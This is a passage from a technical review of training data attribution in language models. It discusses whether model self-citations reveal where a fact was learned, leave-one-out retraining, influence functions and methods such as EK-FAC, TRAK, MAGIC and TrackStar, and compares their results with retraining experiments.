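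Passive indexing showed the same mismatch between training and testing as BioCite. More passes over the training text raised the model's accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6% when it had the full document, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only the question and its own answer.

### When the title gives no clue

But title guessing can't explain everything the models learned. For each RepliQA question and answer, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning. The right title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title ranked above it. A model that always chose the most similar title would therefore have been right less than 10% of the time.

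They then divided the questions into four groups according to how much the title gave away. Citation precision was 55.9% in the easiest group and 49.6% in the next, so the model did benefit from clues. But it was still about 40% in the two hardest groups, even though the right title ranked 761st on average in the hardest. (These figures come from training on RepliQA alone, so they are not comparable with the 24.4% for the full corpus.)

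This is good evidence that the model learned specific links between facts and titles. The similarity measure is imperfect and may have missed clues that the model used, but such clues seem unlikely to account for 40% accuracy among thousands of titles. BioCite's random digits support the same conclusion, since a model can't guess an eight-digit number from the topic of a question.

Huang and colleagues describe these links as genuine associations between facts and identifiers, which seems right. But the pairing hypothesis also predicts them, since active indexing provides much text that pairs facts with titles. The results in the hardest groups rule out superficial guessing as a full explanation, but they do not show that the model can identify which text it learned the fact from.

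### Synthetic text as an intermediate source

Active indexing makes the causal origin harder to identify because the model trains on both the original document and many synthetic questions and answers about it. The synthetic text resembles the hiking guide that gives Lake Varrow's depth "according to the *Varrow Basin Survey*". If the model learned a fact from the synthetic text, the document it cites is at most an indirect source.

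The RepliQA answer scores suggest that the model learned mostly from the synthetic text. Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 24.2% without any training on the articles, 24.8% after training on the articles with their titles, and 31.9% after training on the articles and the synthetic text. Citation precision in the same three conditions was 0.9%, 2.4% and 24.4%.

These comparisons are limited because active indexing involved several times as much training text, and the original articles might have taught the model more if it had seen them more often. Also, no run used the synthetic text without the articles, and the two may work best together. Still, the synthetic text had a large effect on what this particular model knew, while the articles alone had almost none.

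The first of the three scores is surprisingly high for questions about articles the model had never seen. The model that graded the answers was lenient, and some answers may have been easy to guess. Whatever the reason, a correct answer on RepliQA may not have depended on the gold document, whereas a correct answer on BioCite almost certainly did.

The quality of the synthetic text mattered too. Huang and colleagues had two models write questions and answers with citations, then trained Llama-3-8B on each set. Citation precision was 30.6% when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the text and 25.3% when a smaller model did, although the smaller model wrote more. The documents and titles were the same in both cases.

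Huang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text may introduce false statements. It can also attribute them to the source. One of their examples is a set of questions and answers about the article "Jack Arnold (director)". An answer in the set cites the article and says the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s, but the series ran from 1971 to 1973. Another answer says the article gives no specific year for when Arnold began directing episodes, so the model that wrote the text probably inferred the wrong decade from the rest of his career. A model trained on this text could repeat the error and cite the article for it, even though the article doesn't support the claim and the model didn't learn the claim directly from it.

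Whether the original article is a cause depends on when we imagine removing it. If the developers had removed it before generating the synthetic text, there would have been no questions and answers about it, and the model would probably not have learned its invented facts. If they had removed it afterwards and kept the synthetic text, the model might have learned nearly as much. A publisher who wants to know whether its article contributed to a model might care about the first case. The second case shows which training text the model actually learned from, and that is what causal origin means here.

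### Lineage and entailment

Huang and colleagues recognise that the documents that influence a model may differ from those that contain the fact. They argue that active indexing brings the two together because it presents each fact with its document's identifier. When the model later produces the identifier, they write, this "simultaneously evidences both data lineage and factual entailment", where data lineage means the connection between the answer and the training data behind it.

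At the accuracy these models achieved, an identifier is rather weak evidence that the cited document entails the claim. For ELI5, the cited document supported the claim in only 29.3% of citations, so it would be a mistake to trust a citation from this model without opening the document.

A correct citation is stronger evidence of where a model learned a fact when the fact is invented than when it is well known. An invented fact from a RepliQA article appears with the article's title only in that article and in text generated from it. If the model gives the right title when the question contains no clue to it, the model almost certainly learned the pairing from one of those texts, and in that sense the citation leads back to the article. We can conclude this only because the experimenters controlled where the fact and the title appeared. The conclusion would not hold for a well-known finding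 that many other texts attribute to the same paper.

Huang and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues scored whether a citation matched the gold document or whether the cited document entailed the answer. Neither team tested lineage directly by removing a cited document and retraining the model to see whether the answer or the citation would change. This may partly reflect a difference between research traditions. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) notes that researchers who trace an answer after training typically test their methods by removing training examples. Methods that put markers into the training data need a different kind of benchmark, whose documents have explicit markers.

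In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made it harder to find an answer's source by matching topics. They continued pretraining nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, together with paraphrases and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. They then trained a separate program to rank the documents that might support each answer, rather than asking the models for sources. On average, the program placed a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search method.

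Anti-documents would be useful in tests of self-citation because they would expose a model that cites any document on a suitable topic. The tests would still measure whether a cited document supports a claim, not whether the model learned the claim from it. Li and colleagues count a paraphrase as correct along with the original article, so their scores do not depend on which version the model learned the fact from. They call the influence of training examples a "complementary causal question".

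### Naming a whole dataset

Other recent work includes source labels in training. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a system that converts documents into small sets of additional weights. The system tags each passage with a code for its document and position, which the researchers expect to help with later tasks such as citation. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer, and they make the stronger claim that this traces the answer to its origin.

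Researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets, including medical conversations, facts about fictional authors and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Each dataset had its own tag. When a developer added a special marker to the prompt, the model gave a tag after its answer. On questions held out from training, the tag was correct 95.9% of the time for Llama and 95.7% for Qwen, averaged over the datasets.

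Mo and colleagues also trained a separate one-billion-parameter model to sort answers by dataset, and it did slightly better, with 98.0% accuracy on Llama's answers and 98.6% on Qwen's. This classifier had no information about how the other model had learned its answers. The five datasets are different enough to tell apart from the text, so high accuracy on this test does not require access to causal origin.

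The WMDP results suggest that the tag sometimes names a dataset that did not teach the answer. Qwen answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so it must have answered at least 55% correctly both times. It therefore already knew, or could work out or guess, many of the answers before it trained on WMDP. Yet the trained model gave the WMDP tag for every WMDP question. The tag correctly identified where the question came from, which is easier because WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset of the five.

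Mo and colleagues offer a further test as proof that their models trace the origins of knowledge. They rewrote questions from two other datasets as multiple choice, with single-letter answers. The outside methods did very badly, falling to nearly zero on one dataset, while the trained models still gave mostly correct tags. This shows that the tags do not depend on the style of the answer. But the outside methods seem to have worked from the answer alone, and a single letter contains almost no information about its source. The trained models still had the question in their prompts and could have recognised the dataset from its topic.

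Mo and colleagues also tested questions that required facts from two sources. They trained the models on each source separately, then sampled ten responses to each combined question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The Llama model succeeded on 99.6% of the questions but answered only 30.1% correctly. Qwen succeeded on 99.8% and answered 21.3% correctly. As with TriviaQA, the models were much better at naming the sources than at answering the questions.

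Mo and colleagues warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags, which would make fabricated information appear to come from a trustworthy dataset. They call this attack tag spoofing. It is possible because further training can change which tag a model gives for an answer without changing where it learned the answer.

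## How can one measure which documents produced a piece of knowledge?

The most direct way to check whether a document taught a model a fact is to retrain the model without that document and compare the outputs. This comparison is called a retraining counterfactual, and when only one document is removed, the change in the model's output is the leave-one-out effect.

### Training with and without a document

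Suppose developers want to know whether the *Halden Gazetteer* taught a model the depth of Lake Varrow. They train several models on the full data and several more on the same data without the gazetteer. They ask every model how deep the lake is and record the probability it gives to "214 metres". The effect of the gazetteer is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} P(a \mid q;\, D, s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} P(a \mid q;\, D \setminus d,\, s).$$

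Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, $D$ is the training data and $D \setminus d$ is the data without document $d$. The seed $s$ is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the two averages are 0.70 and 0.04, the model's knowledge of the depth depends almost entirely on the gazetteer. If they are 0.70 and 0.69, removing the gazetteer alone makes almost no difference. The developers could also record the probability of a cited title to show which documents produced the citation.

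The formula averages over seeds because training twice on the same data generally gives two different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing a document changes the distribution, but little can be learned about that change from a single pair of runs. Suppose the probability of the right answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a document raises it by 0.01 on average. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the document would appear to lower the probability nearly half the time. To get a standard error half the size of the effect, the developers would need 800 runs of each kind. They could detect an effect as large as 0.66 with a handful of runs.

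Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw this problem in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They removed single training examples, retrained the network, and compared the measured effects with those predicted by a method that doesn't require retraining. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 as they averaged over more seeds, into the hundreds.

An average can also miss part of a document's effect. Suppose every model trained with a document gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, while half the models trained without it give 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, even though the document changes each model's probability by 0.4. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked groups of training examples by their effect on the average output, and again by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8%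 on the concrete task and 11% on a task with handwritten digits, about what we would expect by chance.

Retraining a large language model to run this test is too expensive. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) notes that pretraining is expensive to perform even once. Detecting a small effect might take hundreds of runs, and those runs would test only one document. If the developers didn't already suspect a particular document, they would have to repeat the test for each of the billions of documents in the training data.

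### Testing every document with the same models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a way to reuse the same training runs for every document. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. So about 100 of the models had trained on any given document, and about 300 had not.

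They defined a document's counterfactual memorization as the difference in accuracy between these groups:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \underset{\text{models trained with } x}{\text{average accuracy on } x} \;-\; \underset{\text{models trained without } x}{\text{average accuracy on } x}.$$

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. A news text in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A report about a student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Formulaic notices about stock options scored about 0.04 because the collection had many near-copies, so a model could predict one notice from the others.

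The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them well. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the models could have predicted the document well without training on it.

Counterfactual memorization measures accuracy on a document's own wording, so it does not directly measure what a model learned from the document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also defined counterfactual influence, which uses the same models but measures their accuracy on a different text. If that text were a question about Lake Varrow's depth with its answer, the score would estimate how much the gazetteer contributed to the model's knowledge of the depth.

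Two features of the design limit how far its results apply to ordinary pretraining. The models went through their data 60 times and began to overfit after about five, so single documents probably left stronger traces than they do in a model trained on most documents only once or twice. Each model was also trained on only a quarter of the collection. A document can matter more in that subset than in the full collection, where other documents may make up for its absence.

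Ilyas and colleagues extended the approach in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's response to a particular input from the list of examples the model trained on. In the linear version, each example has a weight that measures its influence, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples in the training set. Fitting these regressions for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, required training some 300,000 models. Zhang and colleagues considered this computationally infeasible even for their own language models, which are tiny by current standards.

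### Deriving the influence function

An influence estimate uses a trained model to calculate how its weights would respond to a small change in the training data, without retraining it. Frank Hampel introduced the method in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents it as a response to the amount of computation that leave-one-out retraining requires.

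Training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

The loss $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model predicts example $i$. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss.

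If document $k$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$ instead. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves the objective unchanged, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes the document by cancelling its share of the average.

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. The new best weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ therefore satisfy

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0,$$

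where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. This must hold for every small $\varepsilon$, so we can differentiate it with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon$ to zero:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta^*).$$

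$H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around its minimum.

What we want to know is how the answer changes, so let $\ell_q = -\log P(a \mid q)$ be the model's loss on the answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change is $-\nabla \ell_q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$. Removing the document means moving $\varepsilon$ from zero to $-1/N$, which gives

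$$\text{change in } \ell_q \text{ after removal} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell_q^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k .$$

The product of the three terms on the right is the document's influence score. A positive score predicts that removing the document will make the answer less likely.

The training gradient, $\nabla \ell_k$, describes how the document pulls on each weight, and the query gradient, $\nabla \ell_q$, describes how the answer's loss responds to each weight. These two terms alone give a positive score if the document pulls the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. One document can hardly move them where the average loss rises steeply from its minimum, but the same pull moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat.

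### An example with one parameter

A hypothetical model can give only two answers for the depth of Lake Varrow, 214 metres or 241 metres. Its single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of answering 214, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It trains on ten sentences, eight with 214 and two with 241. The average loss is smallest when $p = 0.8$.

For a sentence that says 214, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p) = -0.2$. The query gradient is also $-0.2$, since the answer we are asking about is 214. The Hessian is a single number, $p(1-p) = 0.16$. The influence score of the sentence is therefore

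$$(-0.2) \times \frac{1}{0.16} \times (-0.2) = 0.25.$$

With ten sentences, the formula predicts that removing this one will raise the loss on the answer by $0.25/10 = 0.025$, which lowers the probability of 214 from 0.800 to 0.780. We can check this by retraining on the other nine sentences. Seven of them say 214, so the true probability is $7/9$, or 0.778.

A sentence containing 241 has a gradient of $+0.8$ and a score of $-1.0$. The formula predicts that the probability of 214 will rise to 0.884 if that sentence is removed, and retraining gives $8/9$, or 0.889. The predicted changes are slightly too small in both cases because the formula extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change, and removing one sentence in ten is a fairly large change.

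### How EK-FAC and TRAK make the calculation feasible

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. The calculation also needs a gradient for every training document, and each gradient has one entry per weight.

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, approximates the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full table would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 10 million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each direction that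 the small tables define.

This method let Grosse and colleagues study models with up to 52 billion parameters. But they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and examined few answers, as Chang and colleagues point out.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues also introduced in 2023, shrinks the gradients as well. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how well any two gradients line up. It then builds a stand-in for the Hessian out of the shortened gradients themselves. In the form that later methods use,

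$$H \approx G^{\top}G + \lambda I,$$

where each row of $G$ is the shortened gradient of one training example. The small number $\lambda$ prevents directions with almost no curvature from dominating the result when the table is inverted. Averaging the scores over several trained models makes TRAK more accurate.

Shortened gradients also save time, because researchers can store them once and reuse them for every new query. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 sequences of training text. EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, took 20 hours to score 487 queries. LoGRA, a successor to TRAK, took about three and a half minutes but needed roughly 600 gigabytes to store its gradients. Their own method, LoRIF, compresses the stored gradients further, so it can start from longer ones.

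To see how much accuracy these shortcuts lose, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each of 100 random halves of the data. They then measured how well each method's scores predicted which halves would produce a low loss on each query.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Average rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | None | 0.01 |
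| Product of shortened gradients | None | 0.06 |
| LoGRA | Built from shortened gradients | 0.31 |
| LoRIF | Built from compressed gradients | 0.34 |
| EK-FAC | Two small tables per layer | 0.39 |

The LoGRA scores and the plain gradient products used gradients of the same length, so most of the improvement from 0.06 to 0.31 seems to come from including curvature. Even EK-FAC's correlation is far below a perfect 1.

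### Reasons for doubt

The derivation assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum and that the new minimum is close by. The textbook version also assumes that there is only one minimum. Large neural networks have many minima, training often stops before reaching one, and the loss can be almost flat in some directions, so that the Hessian has no inverse.

Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that influence-function estimates often failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in deep networks.

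Bae and colleagues responded in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that influence functions estimate fairly well the effect of adjusting the finished model, rather than retraining it from scratch. The adjustment makes the model fit one document slightly better or worse, while penalising large changes in its weights or in its other predictions.

The two questions can have different answers. If the gazetteer had been missing from the start, the model might have learned the depth of Lake Varrow from some other text. That text had little effect in the actual run because the model already knew the number. A small adjustment to the finished model would not reveal that the other text could have supplied it. An influence score could therefore be a correct answer to Bae and colleagues' question and still be wrong about causal origin.

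Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the poor leave-one-out results more favourably, arguing that retraining is noisy, so an estimate can correlate badly with single runs even if it predicts the average well. They also analyse unrolled differentiation, the method they had tested on the concrete network, which follows the effect of one example through every step of training and doesn't assume a single minimum. They prove that under certain conditions, including a suitably shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, its result approaches the influence function, except for a component in the flat directions of the loss. On the concrete task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

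This shows that influence functions can be useful without the textbook assumptions. But the network had only eight inputs and three small hidden layers, and the proof requires training to run long enough to settle, which developers of large language models don't generally aim for.

### Fixing the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the noise instead of averaging over it. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only a change in the training data can change the model. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Someone who asks where a chatbot learned a fact usually wants to know about that chatbot, so this question may fit causal origin better than one about the average of many models.

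MAGIC treats the whole training run as one calculation and computes the exact slope of the model's final output with respect to each training example's weight. It works backwards through the run, recovering the model's state at each step and adding up the effect each example had there. Using this slope to predict what would happen if an example were removed still gives only a linear estimate.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their attribution method by removing random sets of training examples, each 1% of the data, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The predictions became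 less accurate when they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

MAGIC's correlations are by far the highest for a language model. They suggest that earlier estimates were weak largely because of their approximations, not because the effect of removing examples is inherently hard to predict. The correlations are also high partly because the target was easier, since a fixed seed leaves no random variation to predict. The test removed many examples together, so it doesn't show that MAGIC could identify the one document that taught a fact.

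MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be rerun for every answer. A run takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for one CIFAR-10 image, but it would take as much computation as several pretraining runs for one answer from a large language model. The method also works only when small changes in the data lead to small, regular changes in the model. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training a model for a few hundred steps beforehand usually ensures this, although MAGIC then can't account for anything the model learned during those steps.

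### A leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small

Li and colleagues tested single examples more directly. Before computing any scores, they took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and randomly picked 50 for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen sequences each time, for a total of $50 \times 51 = 2{,}550$ runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the remaining text in the same order. This pairing removes much of the noise that would otherwise hide the effect of a single sequence.

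They measured how each removal changed the model's loss on 487 other passages and averaged the change over the seeds. For each passage, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by influence score, then compared the two rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, with 95% intervals of about ±0.01.

A correlation of 0.40 means that the scores contain real information about causes but are unreliable for any particular document. If scores and effects follow roughly normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen removed sequences would be the more influential one a little under two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since an average over 50 seeds is still imprecise, so the scores could be somewhat more accurate than this.

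The scores seem more useful for choosing large groups of documents. In a separate experiment on the full 232,585 sequences, Li and colleagues removed the quarter with the highest LoRIF scores for a passage and retrained. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 13.1 on average. When they instead removed the quarter with the lowest scores, it fell by 4.2. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the difference must come from which sequences were missing. But the experiment covered only ten passages, and each removal took out more than 58,000 sequences.

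### Facts with a known source

Another way to obtain a ground truth is to use invented facts, as in BioCite. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on several sets of invented facts. In one task, the documents taught the model that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up value.

In one test, each method had to rank the documents about a function above all the others. With one document for each of 50 functions, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With fifty documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. This decline doesn't necessarily mean the scores became worse at predicting the effect of removing a single document, since removing one of fifty may change very little. TRAK's success rate also fell to nearly zero when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents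 in the same format as the test questions, which is harder to explain away.

They trace part of the problem to the gradient. In the one-parameter example, the gradient for a sentence giving the depth as 214 was $-(1-p)$. If the model has learned the depth so well that $p = 0.999$, the gradient is only $-0.001$, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. Less predictable words elsewhere in the document contribute much more, even if they are unrelated to the fact.

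Yu and colleagues corrected for this by using a different loss, whose gradient lacks the factor $1-p$, and by counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, these changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient product from 1% to 100%. On an older benchmark of real facts, the new loss improved agreement with retraining by up to 4.9 times. Some of the earlier methods' poor results may therefore be due to the choice of loss.

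### Ground truth and model size

The strongest test of which document taught a model a fact would be to retrain the model without the suspected document, over enough random seeds, and measure the probability it assigns to the answer. Experiments so far only approximate this test, and they measure less as models get larger.

| Study | Model | Source of ground truth | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
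| Zhang and colleagues | 112 million parameters | 400 models per collection, each trained on a random quarter | Average effect of a document within small random collections |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million | 2,550 runs, each with one or no sequence removed | Effect of single sequences on the loss for other passages |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion | Fine-tuning without a random share of the data, with a fixed seed | Effect of groups of examples on one particular model |
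| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, 4 billion | Invented facts added in fine-tuning | Which set of documents taught a fact, but not how much each contributed |

For larger models, researchers have used the tail-patch test as a substitute for retraining. They train the finished model for one more step on the documents that a method ranks highest, then check whether the answer becomes more likely. Chang and colleagues used the test on a model with 8 billion parameters because retraining it was infeasible, and Li and colleagues used it on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that methods that did well on this test also tended to predict the results of retraining well. This supports using the test to compare methods, but doesn't show that it is accurate for individual documents.

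The tail-patch test measures how one more training step on a document would change a model's answers, so it can't establish that the model learned something from that document during its original training. The *Varrow Basin Survey* was never in the training data, but it could easily pass the test, because a training step on a text that gives the depth as 214 metres would probably make that answer more likely.

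## Are the documents that state a fact the ones that taught it?

To find out where a model learned a fact, researchers usually start with the training documents that state it. This works well for an invented fact, because the experimenters know the model could not have learned it anywhere else. For ordinary facts learned in pretraining, the documents that state a fact only partly overlap with those that influence the model's answer.

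### The first fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They looked for facts that a pretrained model could not yet supply, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences expressing those facts until it could, and treated those sentences as the correct ones to find. Each test question had an average of 83 correct training examples.

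They compared methods based on gradients and on the model's internal representations with BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the language model, but it found the correct sentences more often than the gradient and representation methods.

Akyürek and colleagues suggest that BM25 had an advantage because the questions and the sentences shared much of their wording. The model may also have partly learned some of the facts already, so that training on the sentences changed it little and left the gradient methods little to detect. They therefore built a second benchmark from 5,000 made-up entities with names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The model-based methods were much more competitive on this benchmark, especially when the wording varied.

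A third possibility is that the model learned the fact from a sentence that doesn't state it. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu. A method that ranked this sentence first would score lower because the sentence doesn't state the fact, even if the method was right about the cause. Researchers have to score support and influence separately to tell a poor method from a real mismatch between the two.

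### How TrackStar ranks passages

Chang and colleagues did this for a model with 8 billion parameters. They pretrained it on two passes over C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then built TrackStar, an influence estimate cheap enough to score every one of those passages for thousands of questions. For a training passage $d$ and a question with its answer $q$, the score is

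$$\text{score}(d,q)=\frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla \ell_z}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

The calculation starts with the gradient $\nabla \ell_z$, which for a question covers only the answer's tokens. It divides each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of the gradient for that weight, so that a few weights with very large gradients don't dominate. Multiplying by the random matrix $P$ then shortens the result to 65,536 numbers.

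$R$ replaces the Hessian, as in TRAK, but Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the test questions. This reduces the weight of anything the questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Without this step, many of the top passages merely resembled the template. The last step divides each list of numbers by its length, so that only its direction matters. Otherwise, long irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large. Even in shortened form, the gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

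The test used 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt to complete. For example, the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" has the answer "USA". Each method retrieved ten passages per fact, and Chang and colleagues scored the passages in two ways.

The first score is the share of facts that at least one of the ten passages states or entails. Chang and colleagues call this score "attribution", which readers may take to mean causal origin, but it measures whether the passages support the fact. The second score, from the tail-patch test, is the change in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a single retrieved passage, averaged over the ten passages and all the facts.

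### Different winners on support and influence

Chang and colleagues ran the comparison twice. First they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express. Then they searched all of C4 and used another language model to judge whether each passage supported the fact. In a hand-checked sample, that model wrongly accepted about 13% of the passages and wrongly rejected about 11%. Besides BM25, they included Gecko, a model that searches by similarity of meaning.

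| Method | Wikipedia: support in top ten | Wikipedia: change in answer's probability (points) | C4: support in top ten | C4: change in answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02 | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

The search methods were much better at finding passages that support the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Poor search results don't explain the difference, because when Chang and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact, the probability rose by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's passages.

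TRAK's failure shows how much these results depend on the number of sentences searched. Chang and colleagues scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. TRAK scored 0.401 when searching about 300 sentences per fact, as in earlier tests, and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million.

The tail-patch numbers need more caution than the support numbers. A text can pass the test without having been in the training data, as the Lake Varrow example showed, and the Wikipedia comparison didn't require its sentences to have been there. The test can also miss a passage that taught the model a fact early in training, because training on it again at the end may add almost nothing once the model knows the fact.

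The test also gives gradient methods an advantage. A training step of size $\eta$ on passage $d$ changes the loss on the answer by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla \ell_q \cdot \nabla \ell_d$. This is close to the quantity TrackStar uses to choose passages, so we would expect TrackStar to do well. But the advantage doesn't guarantee a good result, since a version of TrackStar without the curvature correction and the final scaling raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 points on C4.

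So the experiment establishes that the passages most useful for teaching this finished model an answer are often not the ones that state it.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues examined the ten passages that TrackStar ranked highest for each fact. When between 100 and 1,000 passages in C4 mentioned both of a fact's entities, close to 40% of the top passages entailed the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of the name of one entity.

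Some of the other passages resembled the question in form. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the highest-ranked passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage contains no information about Disneyland, but training on it teaches the model to complete "is named after" with a person whose name resembles the place's.

Other passages shared only a first name with the person in question. The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top two passages for that prediction were a biography of a different Alemayehu and a reader's comment about a song by a third Alemayehu. Even if the model knew nothing about Shumye, it could guess an Ethiopian city from his first name. Partial matches like these were more common for rarer facts.

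Common answers also affected which passages ranked highest. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English". For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam, which is good but indirect evidence. Other passages seem to be errors, such as the podcast page ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

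Several of these cases make it doubtful that a fact has a source at all. If the model guesses Addis Ababa from a first name, its answer depends on many documents about many people, so citing any single title as its source would be misleading. A biography of Shumye would support the answer equally well whether or not the model had read it.

The mismatch shrinks as models improve. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for the larger models and later in training. They take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that entails the fact. That is plausible, since a model that has learned who someone was would rely less on guessing from the name. But the mismatch remained at 8 billion parameters, and the trend alone doesn't show how much further it would shrink in much larger models.

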